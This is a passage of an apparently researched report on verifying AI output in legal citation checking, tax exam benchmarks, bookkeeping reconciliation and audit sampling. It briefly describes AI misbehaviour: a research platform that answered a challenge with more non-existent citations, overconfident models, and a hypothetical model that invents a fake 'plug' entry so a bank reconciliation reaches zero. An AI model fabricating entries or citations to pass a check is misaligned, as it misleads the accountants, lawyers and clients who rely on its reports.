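The official page numbers of US opinions come from commercial publishers' printed volumes, and free copies often lack them. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text. The agent is instructed not to report a page citation as wrong if its copy has no page numbers, so it misses some of these errors by design, as would a smarter model with the same copy.

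Missing cases cause the opposite problem, false alarms. About a tenth of the citations in the original briefs were not in CourtListener, mostly because they used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. The test excerpts contained 132 such citations, all of them correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them, apparently treating a failed search as proof that a case was invented. GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code 14. The better agents also searched outside CourtListener. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* there, for example, it searched the web and found a document from another federal court that cited the case.

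CourtListener also doesn't record whether a case is still good law, and citing an overruled case is not one of the benchmark's five error types. A checker with a perfect score could therefore approve a brief that relies on an overruled case.

Access to a better database would help, but Westlaw and Lexis charge for it, and people without a lawyer usually can't pay. Canada has a free database of judgments from all its courts, CanLII. One Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple search there is enough to show whether a case exists. But Liu and colleagues point out in their blog post that CanLII doesn't let AI agents search it.

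Gaps in a database can distort research on hallucinations as well. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), Ovcharov, who works at a Ukrainian legal AI company, corrects an earlier version of the same study. Four AI models had answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and Ovcharov counted any cited article as hallucinated if it was missing from a database of the statutes that Ukrainian courts had cited.

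When checked against a database built from about 467,000 court citations, between 15% and 21% of the four models' citations seemed to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later, the database had grown to 331 million citations, and the rate for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%. The ranking of the models also changed, although the differences between them were never statistically significant.

The low figures are correct. Ovcharov had checked 54 citations that the smaller database had rejected from a fifth system's answers, and all 54 articles were real. They included six consecutive articles of the Customs Code, cited in an answer about customs offenses. The larger database rejected only four of the articles the models cited. Two were invented, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. The third was real, but no court in the database had cited it. Ovcharov couldn't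 classify the fourth, which may have been repealed.

A vendor's hallucination rate therefore means little unless the vendor also says which database it used and how complete that database is. Even with a complete database, this method shows only that an article exists.

### Giving the checker the right opinion

If the checker already has the right opinion, it only has to decide whether the opinion supports the claim. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), Demir and Canbaz tested seven models on this task alone. They used recent decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 one-line claims of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". A quarter of the claims were supported by the decision, half contradicted it, and a quarter added something it didn't mention.

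The models gave the right label to between 81% and 97% of the claims. The best was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to build the benchmark. The results suggest that much of the difficulty in the Princeton test was in finding the right text, although the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to compare directly.

On average, the models accepted as supported 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it didn't mention. The hardest unmentioned claims were false statements that the court had discussed an earlier case. Noticing that something is absent requires reading the whole opinion, and a plausible addition has few signs that it is unsupported.

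Models also used their own knowledge of the law to fill gaps in the decisions. One claim described an appeal as concerning "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only a section number of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, but most models accepted the claim because that section covers the offense. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error. A lawyer might well disagree, since the description is accurate and anyone can confirm it by reading the statute. But the same habit would lead a model to approve a claim that misdescribes the case if the claim states the law correctly.

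### Attaching a source to every claim

A checker that receives a finished brief has to work out which claim belongs to which source. In *GANDR* (2026), Qian, Wang and colleagues describe a system that links each claim to its source during drafting and checks them afterwards. It consists of a Drafter and a Critic, which are the same language model with different instructions.

The Drafter receives a question and eight retrieved passages. It writes an answer in five labeled parts (conclusion, rule, explanation, application and the conclusion again) and must put a passage identifier after every claim in the explanation and application. The Critic then receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning, which might bias its verdicts. It splits the draft into individual claims and labels each supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. The user gets these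 verdicts along with the answer.

In one example, the Drafter wrote that a marketing agreement does not address ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause about revenue sharing. The Critic marked the claim as unsupported. The claim may still be true, because no single clause can show that a contract leaves something out. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not handle such claims well.

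GANDR was tested on 185 legal questions. An answer counted as correct only if its conclusion was right, as decided by an LLM judge, and every citation led to one of the retrieved passages. By this measure, 70.8% of GANDR's answers were correct, compared with 59.5% for a single model whose answers had the same five parts.

The Critic does not account for this lead. The system releases a draft as soon as an ordinary program finds all five parts in it, whatever the Critic's verdict, and 98.6% of runs ended that way on the first draft. Making the Drafter instead rewrite until at least 95% of its claims passed the check lowered the share of correct answers to 48.1%.

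The verdicts are still useful as warnings. Two annotators with legal training labeled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's verdicts, and agreed on 131. They found fault with 80% of the claims the Critic had flagged. But the published percentages imply that they also found fault with about 11 of the 35 claims the Critic had passed, so a user can't safely skip checking those. The annotators were collaborators on the project, which may have influenced their labels.

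### Can one model check another?

A model that checks citations from memory is of little use. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), Chen, Yin and Zhou gave 21 models legal questions based on real opinions and asked which cases the court had cited. The models had no access to a database, and none scored more than 7 out of 100. They did better at judging whether a given case was the right one to cite, but those scores are hard to interpret because a very small model that could recall almost no citations scored 91, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best at recalling them, scored 70.

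A second model can help a great deal if it has the opinion to read, especially if it makes different mistakes from the first. All seven models misjudged only 8 of Demir and Canbaz's 3,396 claims. If a lawyer had checked every claim that at least one model rejected, at most 8 of the roughly 2,550 bad claims would have been missed. The models' error rates imply that no more than about 15% of the sound claims would have been flagged, so the extra work would have been modest. This method would probably work less well on a real brief, where the models also have to find the opinions and may all search the same incomplete database.

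Using the same model as both writer and checker is riskier because it may accept its own mistakes. Qian and colleagues therefore hid the Drafter's reasoning from the Critic, but they note that the two could still share a bias. They have not yet tried a different model as the Critic.

Asking an AI to repair errors is even riskier. In a Louisiana injury case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven false or misrepresented quotations and imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course on using AI, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* also relied on repeated AI review.

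The check also has to come after the last edit. A Maryland law firm told a federal judge that it had researched its cases in Westlaw and then used an AI tool to edit the briefs, and that the tool had introduced errors into the quotations. The Daily Record reports that the firm has stopped using AI to edit documents that contain case citations.

On this evidence, a lawyer can use a model that can read the sources to decide which citations to check first, but can't rely on it to confirm that the rest are fine. The model also checks only the citations in the document, so it won't detect a controlling judgment that the brief omits.

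## Tax and accounting answers marked against model solutions: the Vienna benchmark

Exam questions in tax and accounting come with an examiner's model solution, which can be used to check an AI's answers. The Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU) used such solutions to test 20 language models on 564 tasks, most of them in Austrian tax law. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 83.2% on average but got only 53.0% of the tasks fully right.

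Kaburek (2026) calls the benchmark AccountingBench in the talk *Large Language Models auf dem Prüfstand*. The talk was on 4 September 2026, according to WU Wien's invitation, *Einladung 9. Symposium Steuern & Bilanzen* (2026). The company Penrose uses the same name for an unrelated test in which AI agents keep a software company's books.

### How the answers get their marks

Of the tasks, 392 come from professional exams, 116 are at master's level, and 56 are at the level of Austria's vocational secondary schools. Each model answered every task three times and stated how confident it was in its answer.

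A formula marks the 208 multiple-choice and single-choice tasks, and numerical answers count as right if they fall within a tolerance set for the task. An LLM judge marks the 333 free-text tasks from 0 to 100 by comparing each answer with the model solution and a list of criteria. If the 45-euro champagne were an exam question, the criteria might include the 50-euro limit, the yearly total, VAT and the duty to record gifts separately. An answer that gave only the correct limit might get 25 points or 50, depending on how much weight the judge gives each criterion.

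Kaburek warns that these marks are uncertain because the judge is also a language model, and considers the ranking of the models more robust than any single score. That makes sense if the judge's errors affect all models alike. For example, a judge that is too strict about missing details might take five points off every model and leave the order unchanged. But LLM judges also favor related models, which could change the order. Kaburek's slides don't include the judge's name or how often it agrees with experts.

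The top two models are close, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The interval is 80.9% to 85.5% for Claude Opus 5, in first place, and 78.0% to 83.1% for Claude Fable 5, in second.

### Can a language model mark a tax exam?

Three other 2026 evaluations compared LLM judges with human experts, and the results varied widely.

*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) split the model solutions to 115 German university tax exam questions into 752 statements, each worth between 0.5 and 13 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided how many points an answer earned for each statement. Three people with a background in tax law marked a sample in the same way. All three gave the same score on only three of the 20 statements they had all marked. GPT-4o still ranked the answers much as the human marks did, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

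The sample deliberately included many partly right answers, which are the hardest to mark, so the three would probably agree more often on a whole exam. Wind and colleagues conclude that the automated scores are suitable for comparing models but not for establishing whether an answer is legally correct. This supports Kaburek's view of the Vienna ranking.

AI judges did much worse in a Romanian test. In *RO-FIN-LLM*, Olariu, Buinceanu and colleagues (2026) had 12 specialists with more than ten years' experience decide whether 180 AI answers about tax, accounting and business rules were correct. Three language models judged the same answers, and their majority verdict matched the specialists' only 57% of the time.

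The specialists' majority accepted 151 of the 180 answers, while Claude and GPT-5 as judges accepted 67 each. The specialists also accepted every answer that either judge passed, so a pass was reliable. But they accepted 84 of the 113 answers that each judge rejected, so a rejection was weak evidence that an answer was wrong. The specialists may have been too generous, though, since they still called an answer correct about 65% of the time when they rated its correctness 3 out of 5.

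An LLM judge did far better in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 160 month-end accounting tasks. It agreed with the majority of three experts on 97.1% of 1,687 decisions, and the experts agreed with one another 92.8% of the time. Here the experts had written about 14 yes-or-no criteria per task, each covering a single fact or judgment.

The wording of the criteria probably explains much of the difference. A marker asked "Is this answer correct?" has to decide how much a small gap matters, and experts disagree about that too. Checking whether an answer contains a particular figure is much easier. The Vienna judge has criteria for each task but gives a mark out of 100, so its marks are probably less reliable than the yes-or-no decisions of Benchek and colleagues.

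### What the models scored

These are the results for the four best models and three weaker ones:

| Model | Average score | Fully right | Calculations | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.2% | 53.0% | 44.3% | 78.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 52.3% | 41.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9% | 46.6% | 52.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.7% | 45.2% | 40.2% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.3% | 30.9% | 34.3% | 90.1% |
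| Mistral Large 3 | 52.2% | 28.7% | 23.0% | 94.4% |
| Mercury 2 | 43.6% | 24.3% | 19.0% | 92.3% |

The average score includes partial credit. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 64 points out of 100 on the answers that were not fully right. Such answers are hard to review because the correct parts make the rest look trustworthy. But a judge that marks out of 100 may deduct points for trivial flaws, so more than 53.0% of the answers may have been good enough to use.

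The models' scores differed much less on multiple-choice questions than on free-text questions. Mercury 2, the weakest model, scored 78.2% on multiple choice and 23.5% on free text, while Claude Opus 5 scored 94.0% and 76.8%. The free-text scores are more relevant because clients don't give their advisers a list of possible answers.

Claude Opus 5 cost about ten cents per task, 45 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 68.4% and which Kaburek calls the best value in the test. But an adviser who charges 120 euros an hour earns ten cents in three seconds, so the better model is worth its price if it saves more than a few seconds of checking.

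The test included no Google model and no model released since the talk in September. Kaburek tested language models on their own, so the scores don't show how a research tool such as Otto Schmidt's Answers would do with its database of commentaries.

### International standards and national tax law

Many countries use the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) for the accounts of listed companies. Austria also has its own tax laws and accounting rules, the latter in its commercial code (UGB). The 20 models averaged 81.3% on IFRS tasks, 76.4% on UGB tasks and 58.1% on Austrian tax law.

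Kaburek's explanation is that IFRS is the same worldwide and well documented, while Austrian tax law depends heavily on interpretation and keeps changing. This is plausible, since a model's training data must contain far more text about IFRS than about the tax law of a country of nine million people. In *TaxPraBen* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, Chinese models did better than others on Chinese tax terms and policies, which fits the same explanation.

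The difference between IFRS and the UGB may be due to chance, because the benchmark has only 69 IFRS tasks and 34 UGB tasks, and three of the models did better on the UGB. The drop in tax law is much larger and occurs for every model, ranging from 12.5 percentage points below IFRS for Claude Fable 5 to 38.5 points below for Kimi K2.6.

Question format could account for some of that drop, however. The 20 models averaged about 87% on multiple choice and 53% on free text, a bigger gap than between IFRS and tax law. If the tax tasks were mostly free text and the IFRS tasks mostly multiple choice, the models could know both subjects equally well and still score lower on tax. Kaburek's slides don't break down the legal subjects by question format, so we can't tell how much of the 23-point gap arises because national tax law is harder for the models.

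A good result on IFRS or on a US accounting exam is poor evidence that a model knows Austrian tax law. For an adviser in Vienna, the tax score alone is more useful, and Claude Opus 5 scored 79.6% on tax.

### Calculations without a calculator

The models did worst on the 68 calculation tasks, averaging 34.0%, compared with 69.5% for legal interpretation and 66.5% for journal entries. GPT-5.5, the best at calculations, scored only 52.3%.

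The models apparently worked without a calculator, web search or statute texts, since the slides mention none. The average input was between about 360 and 710 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model, so the prompts could have included at most a paragraph or two of law.

The low scores probably come more from legal mistakes than from bad arithmetic. A tax calculation consists of many small legal decisions, and one wrong decision makes the total wrong. In the German company car example, the right answer was 725 euros a month, but a model that leaves out the commute gets 500 euros even if it multiplies correctly. Looking up the rule might prevent that mistake, whereas using a calculator would not.

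Access to sources did help in the Romanian test. Olariu and colleagues put 1,045 questions to three models, with and without web search, and had strict LLM judges assess the answers for correctness, legal citations and clarity. Of the answers that passed on all three, 61.6% came from models with search. But only 8% of all answers passed, and the judges found that even the best model got its legal citations right in only 16.1% of its answers.

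In *APEX-Accounting* the models had 91 tools, including spreadsheets, accounting software and the ability to run code, but the best one, Claude Fable 5, met only 56.4% of the criteria. The researchers examined low-scoring attempts by the three best models and classed 59% to 79% of the failures as reasoning errors. The tasks are too different from the Vienna ones to predict how much tools would raise the 34.0%, but tools alone would probably not bring it close to 100%.

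### What a model's confidence is worth

Advisers would save a lot of time if they could skip checking a model's high-confidence answers. That requires good calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In the Vienna test, 19 of the 20 models were overconfident. Mercury 2 was the most overconfident, with an average confidence of 92.3% and an average score of 43.6%.

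Across all models, 36.6% of the answers came with 90% to 100% confidence, and 76.3% of those were right. Out of 1,000 answers, an adviser who left the confident ones unchecked would accept 366, of which about 87 would be wrong. The models' average score implies that the other 634 answers contain roughly 260 errors, if a half-right answer counts as half an error. The error rate is about 24% among the confident answers and 41% among the rest. Confidence is useful for deciding what to check first, but an adviser who skips the confident answers will miss about a quarter of the errors.

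These figures combine models that behave very differently, and an adviser normally uses only one or two. Claude Opus 5 was the only model whose average confidence (78.0%) was lower than its score (83.2%). But that score includes partial credit, and only 53.0% of its tasks were fully right. If an adviser reads 78% as the chance that an answer contains no errors, even Claude Opus 5's confidence was far too high.

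A model can also be well calibrated on average and still be useless for choosing what to check. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average confidence of 69.9% and scored 69.0%. A model that attached "69%" to every answer would match its score just as well, but an adviser couldn't use those ratings to decide which answers to check first. The ratings help with that only if the model is right more often when it is more confident, and an average can't show whether it is.

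The models' confidence was least reliable for calculations, where it exceeded their score by 32.4 percentage points. Their confidence fell to about 66% on these tasks, from an overall average of about 82%, but their scores fell by twice as much. Kaburek advises choosing what to check by the type of task and the area of law, and ignoring the model's confidence. An adviser who follows this would recalculate every figure and look up the rule behind each step.

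Research tools often answer in a confident tone without giving a percentage. In an article for CalCPA, the tax partner Celia Lau describes putting the same questions to two AI tax research platforms. They often gave opposite answers with equal confidence, and neither was consistently right. Lau asked about a business that wanted to elect into a California tax but had missed a required payment in June. One platform answered that the business would owe penalties and interest, when it could no longer make the election for that year. The platform's citations either did not exist or did not support its answer, and when Lau objected, it supplied more citations with the same problems.

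The disagreement between the platforms was more useful to Lau than their confidence, because two opposite answers can't both be right. Asking one model the same question several times can also reveal uncertainty. Benchek and colleagues ran each task eight times per model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6% completely right all eight times. Agreement between answers is weaker evidence than disagreement, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

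### From exam questions to client work

Kaburek lists three limitations of the benchmark. It doesn't measure real professional reasoning about new facts. AI companies train their models on exam-like tasks, so part of the score may reflect familiarity with the format. Some of the legal sources and model solutions are public, so an AI model may have memorized them. These limitations would make the scores overstate how well AI would do on client work, though the lack of sources and tools would have the opposite effect.

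An exam question also includes every fact the answer needs. A question about the champagne would list the client's other gifts and the company's VAT status. A real client may mention only the price of the bottle, and part of an adviser's job is to ask about the rest. The examiner may also take one side in a dispute such as the one over the flat tax. A judge might then take points off an answer that reported both sides, although a client would want to know about the dispute.

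Claus Koss, a professor in Regensburg, gave a free chatbot an exam in accounting and tax law, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Praxistauglich oder nicht?* (2026). The chatbot handled standard questions and typical trick questions reliably. But on a whole tax case, Koss got a proper solution only by asking follow-up questions, and without them the results would have contained errors. Koss believes this applies directly to real tax work. The test covered only one exam and one unnamed chatbot. A layperson might also do worse, because Koss already knew which answers needed a follow-up.

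Claude Opus 5 scored 94.2% on the master's-level tasks, 82.7% on the professional exams and only 63.9% on the vocational school tasks, possibly because the school tasks contain more calculations. A person who passes a master's exam in accounting can almost certainly do the bookkeeping taught at a vocational school, but an adviser can't assume that a model that passes a hard exam will manage the routine work.

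The tasks in *APEX-Accounting* are closer to that routine work. The model gets a short request and has to find the relevant documents, about seven or eight per task, in the files of an invented company. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5% on the Vienna benchmark and 56.4% on *APEX-Accounting*, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.7% and 51.5%. The two benchmarks are scored differently, so the size of the drop means little, but working from a company's files was probably harder for both models than working from a finished exam question. The *APEX-Accounting* tasks cover only a single month-end, so they don't show what happens when an AI keeps the books for many months and builds on its own mistakes.

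A practising reviewer also needs to see how the AI reached its answer. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *BIGFINANCEBENCH*, argue that a financial analysis is useful for decisions only if another analyst can trace its sources, accounting definitions, assumptions and calculations. A correct total can earn full marks in an exam that grades only the result, but an adviser who has to defend that total in a tax audit also needs the steps.

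Kaburek is asking firms for complex cases from their daily work, to be anonymized and added to the benchmark. Experts will first have to agree on a solution to each case, then revise it whenever the law changes.

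## Bookkeeping by AI: reconciliation and audit sampling as partial tests

Kaburek's new cases will each need a solution that experts have agreed on, but bookkeeping has older checks that don't. Bookkeepers compare figures that should match, and auditors, who examine a company's accounts from outside, test a sample of the entries. Software can do much of this work, so an AI that keeps books can check itself far more often than one that writes legal advice. But the books can pass all of these checks and still be wrong.

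### A ledger that balances

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. A debit increases an expense or an asset, such as money in the bank. A credit reduces an asset, or increases sales or the owner's capital. Total debits must therefore equal total credits, and if they don't, the books contain a mistake.

Here is the first month of a small German company, leaving out VAT:

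| Transaction | Debit | Credit | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner puts in money | Bank | Capital | 5,000 euros |
| A client pays for work | Bank | Sales | 2,000 euros |
| The company pays its rent | Rent | Bank | 800 euros |
| The company buys champagne and wine for the client | Office supplies | Bank | 65 euros |

The bank account ends the month at 6,135 euros. Adding 800 for rent and 65 for office supplies gives 7,000 euros on the debit side. Capital and sales also come to 7,000, so the ledger balances.

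The bookkeeper then reconciles the ledger with the bank statement, which means explaining every difference between them. The statement might show 6,200 euros because the 65-euro payment for the bottles went out on the last evening of the month and the bank processed it the next morning. Subtracting that payment gives 6,135 euros, which matches the ledger, so the reconciliation passes too.

Only the receipt shows the error. It lists a bottle of champagne for 45 euros and a bottle of wine for 20, which are not office supplies. Both went to the same client, so together they exceed the 50-euro limit and the company can't deduct them. Its taxable profit is 1,200 euros, not the 1,135 in the ledger. The receipt doesn't name the client, so even someone who reads it must know or ask who got the bottles.

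| Mistake | Do debits equal credits? | Does the bank balance match? | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 euros on one side, 56 on the other | No | Depends on which side is wrong | Adding up the ledger |
| 56 euros on both sides | Yes | No | The bank statement |
| One payment entered twice | Yes | No | The bank statement |
| A gift entered as office supplies | Yes | Yes | The receipt, read by someone who knows the tax rule |
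| An unpaid bill that nobody entered | Yes | Yes | The bill, if someone starts from the bills |

Even a person who compared every ledger entry with its document would miss the unpaid bill, because it has no entry. To find it, they would have to start from the documents and check that each one is in the ledger.

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests using generative AI to scan documents and propose how to classify transactions. This is sensible because reading invoices takes people a long time. But classification is the step that accountants can't test against the ledger's totals or the bank statement.

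### The Penrose test

In 2025 Penrose, a New York company, tested whether language models could close a real business's books each month, which means completing the records and settling the balances. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the test used a year of data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' balances with those of human accountants. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants', but their results got worse as the year went on.

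Errors can grow in this way because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances, and because a model may copy its earlier treatment of a similar payment. Suppose a software company gains one customer a month, and each pays 1,200 euros in advance for a year's subscription. After a month, the company has earned only 100 euros of the first payment. The other 1,100 euros is a liability because the company still owes eleven months of service.

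A model that records the whole payment as sales understates the liability by 1,100 euros in the first month. If it repeats the mistake with every new customer, twelve times in twelve months, the liability ends up 6,600 euros too low, even though the bank reconciliation passes every month.

A reconciliation is also easy to cheat. Suppose the bank has charged a 30-euro fee that isn't in the ledger, and a model is told to bring the difference to zero. The model could invent 30 euros of postage, an entry accountants call a plug. That would be worse than leaving the 30 euros unexplained, because the books would match the bank and the next reviewer would have no difference to investigate. A firm that lets an AI reconcile accounts should require a document for every entry and look hardest at the entries made just before the difference reached zero.

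Several companies and researchers have tested AI on accounting work since Benchek and colleagues did. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 general models on 101 workflows, including bank reconciliation and the month-end close. The best model was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. Later in 2026, Grok 4.5 scored 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 83.2%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*.

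Other results range from much lower to slightly higher. *Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 172 finance and accounting workflows built from the files of real companies. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of them, averaging 16.8 minutes per workflow, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper. Digits, another accounting software company, reports 87% for the best general model, apparently for categorizing transactions, which is a narrower job. Both software companies have an interest in showing that a general model isn't enough without their product.

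These scores are for separate tasks, whereas the Penrose test followed one set of books through a year. If a model had an 84.2% chance of closing each month correctly, and the months were independent, it would get all twelve right only about 13% of the time (0.842^12). The months aren't independent, because an uncorrected error in one can make later months wrong too. A human who corrects the books every month would prevent this.

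AI may already be able to keep simple books. Moriarity (2026) tried something like the Penrose test on the books of a small business Moriarity owns. The paper's title, *Claude is my accountant now*, suggests that it went well, but Moriarity says the data were significantly easier to work with than Penrose's.

### Fifty-nine entries

An auditor who doesn't trust an AI's entries can compare some of them with the documents behind them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying an audit procedure to less than 100% of the items in an account balance or class of transactions, in order to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. An earlier version of the standard justifies the resulting uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion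 could do.

Say an AI made 2,000 entries in a year and the auditor picks 59 at random. If 5% of the entries were wrong, each pick would have a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 59 were right would be:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

So if the error rate were 5% or more, the auditor would see a clean sample less than one time in 20. A clean sample therefore supports an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. With 58 entries, the chance of a clean sample at a 5% error rate would be 0.051, slightly above the 0.05 limit.

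That is a weaker result than it may sound. An error rate just below 5% would mean almost 100 wrong entries out of 2,000. If 60 entries were wrong, the auditor would still get a clean sample about 17% of the time. Stronger claims quickly require much larger samples:

| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Random entries needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
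| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

With only 2,000 entries, an auditor who wanted the last result would do better to check them all. If one of the 59 sampled entries has an error, the auditor can conclude only that the error rate is below about 7.8%, and would need a sample of 93 with no more than one error to lower that limit to 5%.

Auditors consider the size of errors in money as well as their number. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. According to the audit software company Fieldguide, auditors set a tolerable misstatement for each group of entries, which must be low enough that uncorrected and undetected errors can't add up to a material misstatement. A smaller tolerable misstatement requires a larger sample.

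Materiality has no single correct figure to check against either. When ICAEW gave several AI models audit tasks in 2025, their materiality figures varied a lot. Claude suggested the lowest, based on profit before tax. The choice of base can matter a great deal. Auditors commonly use 5% of profit or 1% of sales as a rule of thumb. For a company with 10 million euros in sales and 400,000 euros in profit, the first gives 20,000 euros and the second gives 100,000 euros, so an error of 50,000 euros would be material only under the first.

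### Errors that a sample misses

A random sample can easily miss a few large errors. If four of the 2,000 entries are each wrong by 50,000 euros, the accounts may be off by 200,000 euros, but a random sample of 59 will miss all four about 89% of the time. The auditor's conclusion that the error rate is below 5% would still be true, because the actual rate is 0.2%.

Auditors address this by checking the largest entries separately or by sampling euros instead of entries. If the ledger's entries total 10 million euros and the four wrong ones are fictitious payments of 50,000 euros each, they account for 2% of the euros. An auditor who picks 59 euros at random and checks the entry each one belongs to has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. But this method is bad at finding entries that are too small. If an AI reads a 50,000-euro bill as 50 euros, the auditor will almost never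 pick it.

A sample of recorded entries cannot include a missing one. Open Exam Prep's study guide *21.1 Audit Sampling Risk and Sample Design* tells future accountants to match the group they sample to the question. To test whether recorded sales happened, they sample recorded entries. To look for unrecorded debts, they start from places such as records of goods received that match no entry, and payments made after year-end.

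The auditor can also select an entry that contains an error and fail to notice it. For example, an auditor who checks the 65-euro entry only against a receipt for 65 euros will miss the error. The PCAOB's earlier standard calls this nonsampling risk, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The 59-entry calculation leaves this risk out because it assumes that the auditor judges every sampled entry correctly.

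### Testing tax software by changing the taxpayer

The opening section described a test that compares two taxpayers who differ only in that one is blind. Computer scientists call this metamorphic testing. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks how the output changes, without knowing the right output for either input. For example, a program that calculates sines must give the same result for x and for x + 2π.

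Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, used this method on OpenTaxSolver, a free US tax program. Working with tax experts, they derived 16 rules for the tax year 2020 from official forms and guidance. One says that an older taxpayer's refund can't be smaller than that of a younger but otherwise identical one. With F for the refund, which is negative if the taxpayer owes money:

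If x and y differ only in age, and age(x) ≥ age(y), then F(x) ≥ F(y).

Another rule concerns the earned income tax credit, which is for people with low and moderate incomes. In 2020, a married couple filing jointly could not get the credit if their income was above $56,844. If a couple with an income of $60,000 claims a $500 credit, their refund should be the same as without the claim. If it goes up by $500, the tester can tell, without working out the couple's taxes, that the program failed to check the income limit.

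The researchers' software generated more than 18,000 tests of this rule in 15 minutes. The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver failed all of them, although the 2018 and 2019 versions had passed the equivalent tests for their years. An annual update had apparently introduced the error, so such tests are worth repeating after every change.

The method also uses the arithmetic of audit sampling. Starting from one invented taxpayer, the software tries variations until 90 in a row have passed. If 5% of the variations failed, the chance of 90 passing in a row would be about 1% (0.95^90).

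Metamorphic tests depend on somebody reading the law correctly. In 2020, married people who filed separately could not get the credit, but a change in the law let them claim it for 2021. A tester who kept the old rule would have reported correct software as faulty. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues have AI agents derive the rules from legal documents, because writing them by hand is tedious. But if the same model writes both the program and the test from the same misreading of the law, the program will pass the test.

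The method also has trouble when a program leaves out a relevant question, because a tester can't change an answer that the program has no field for. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues mention an official US study of tax software for 2005, which used four invented taxpayers, some of whom qualified for relief after Hurricane Katrina. Several programs included no question about this, so those taxpayers would have missed out on the relief.

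One could test an AI research tool in the same way. If a client receives another gift, the champagne may stop being deductible for the company, but it can't become deductible. If the tool's answers broke this rule, at least one of them would be wrong, and no expert would have to grade them to show it. But a tool that still used the 35-euro limit would pass, because its answers would follow the rule despite the wrong limit.

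### Can one sample a legal opinion?

Lawyers also use sampling. In a large lawsuit, a party may have to find and hand over every relevant document among hundreds of thousands. In technology-assisted review, software picks out the documents that seem relevant, and lawyers check samples to estimate how well it did.

Suppose the software selects 10,000 of 100,000 documents. Lawyers check 500 of those and find 400 relevant, so precision is about 80% and the selection contains roughly 8,000 relevant documents. They also check 1,500 of the 90,000 rejected documents and find 15 relevant, or 1%, which suggests the software missed about 900. Recall is therefore about 90% (8,000 / 8,900). The precision and recall figures are both estimates with a margin of error.

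Williams argues that this approach doesn't carry over to a document written by AI, where "statistical methods do not apply". Document review deals with a fixed, finite set of documents, so recall has a known denominator. A generated document is a single piece of writing, not a sample from anything, so a judgment about it does not generalize.

Sampling doesn't save much work when checking a single opinion or brief. In a brief with 60 citations, a 5% error rate means three wrong ones. If a random check of 38 citations finds no errors, the checker can rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence. But 38 is almost two thirds of the citations, and up to two of the rest could still be wrong. The citations also differ in importance, since one may decide the case while ten others add little. And sampling the citations can't reveal a controlling judgment that the brief omits.

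But sampling can test the tool that writes the opinions. A tax firm whose AI answers 5,000 routine questions a year could have an expert check 59 answers at random. If all 59 were right, the firm could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the year's answers were wrong. The expert would have to be reliable, and the result might not hold for next year's questions or after the vendor changed the model. Williams would presumably not object, since the same paper calls for error rates for legal AI tools.

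Such a result would help the firm decide whether to use the tool and how closely to review its answers. It would give an individual client little assurance, because an error rate just below 5% could still leave almost 250 clients with wrong answers. An auditor can tolerate small errors that don't add up to a material one, because people who read a company's accounts mostly rely on totals. But each client relies on a single answer, so it doesn't help them if the other 4,999 are right.

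This difference matters more than whether the set of documents is fixed. Document review has a fixed set, but 90% recall is still inadequate if one of the 900 missed documents is the email that would have decided the lawsuit.

### What audit firms know about their tools

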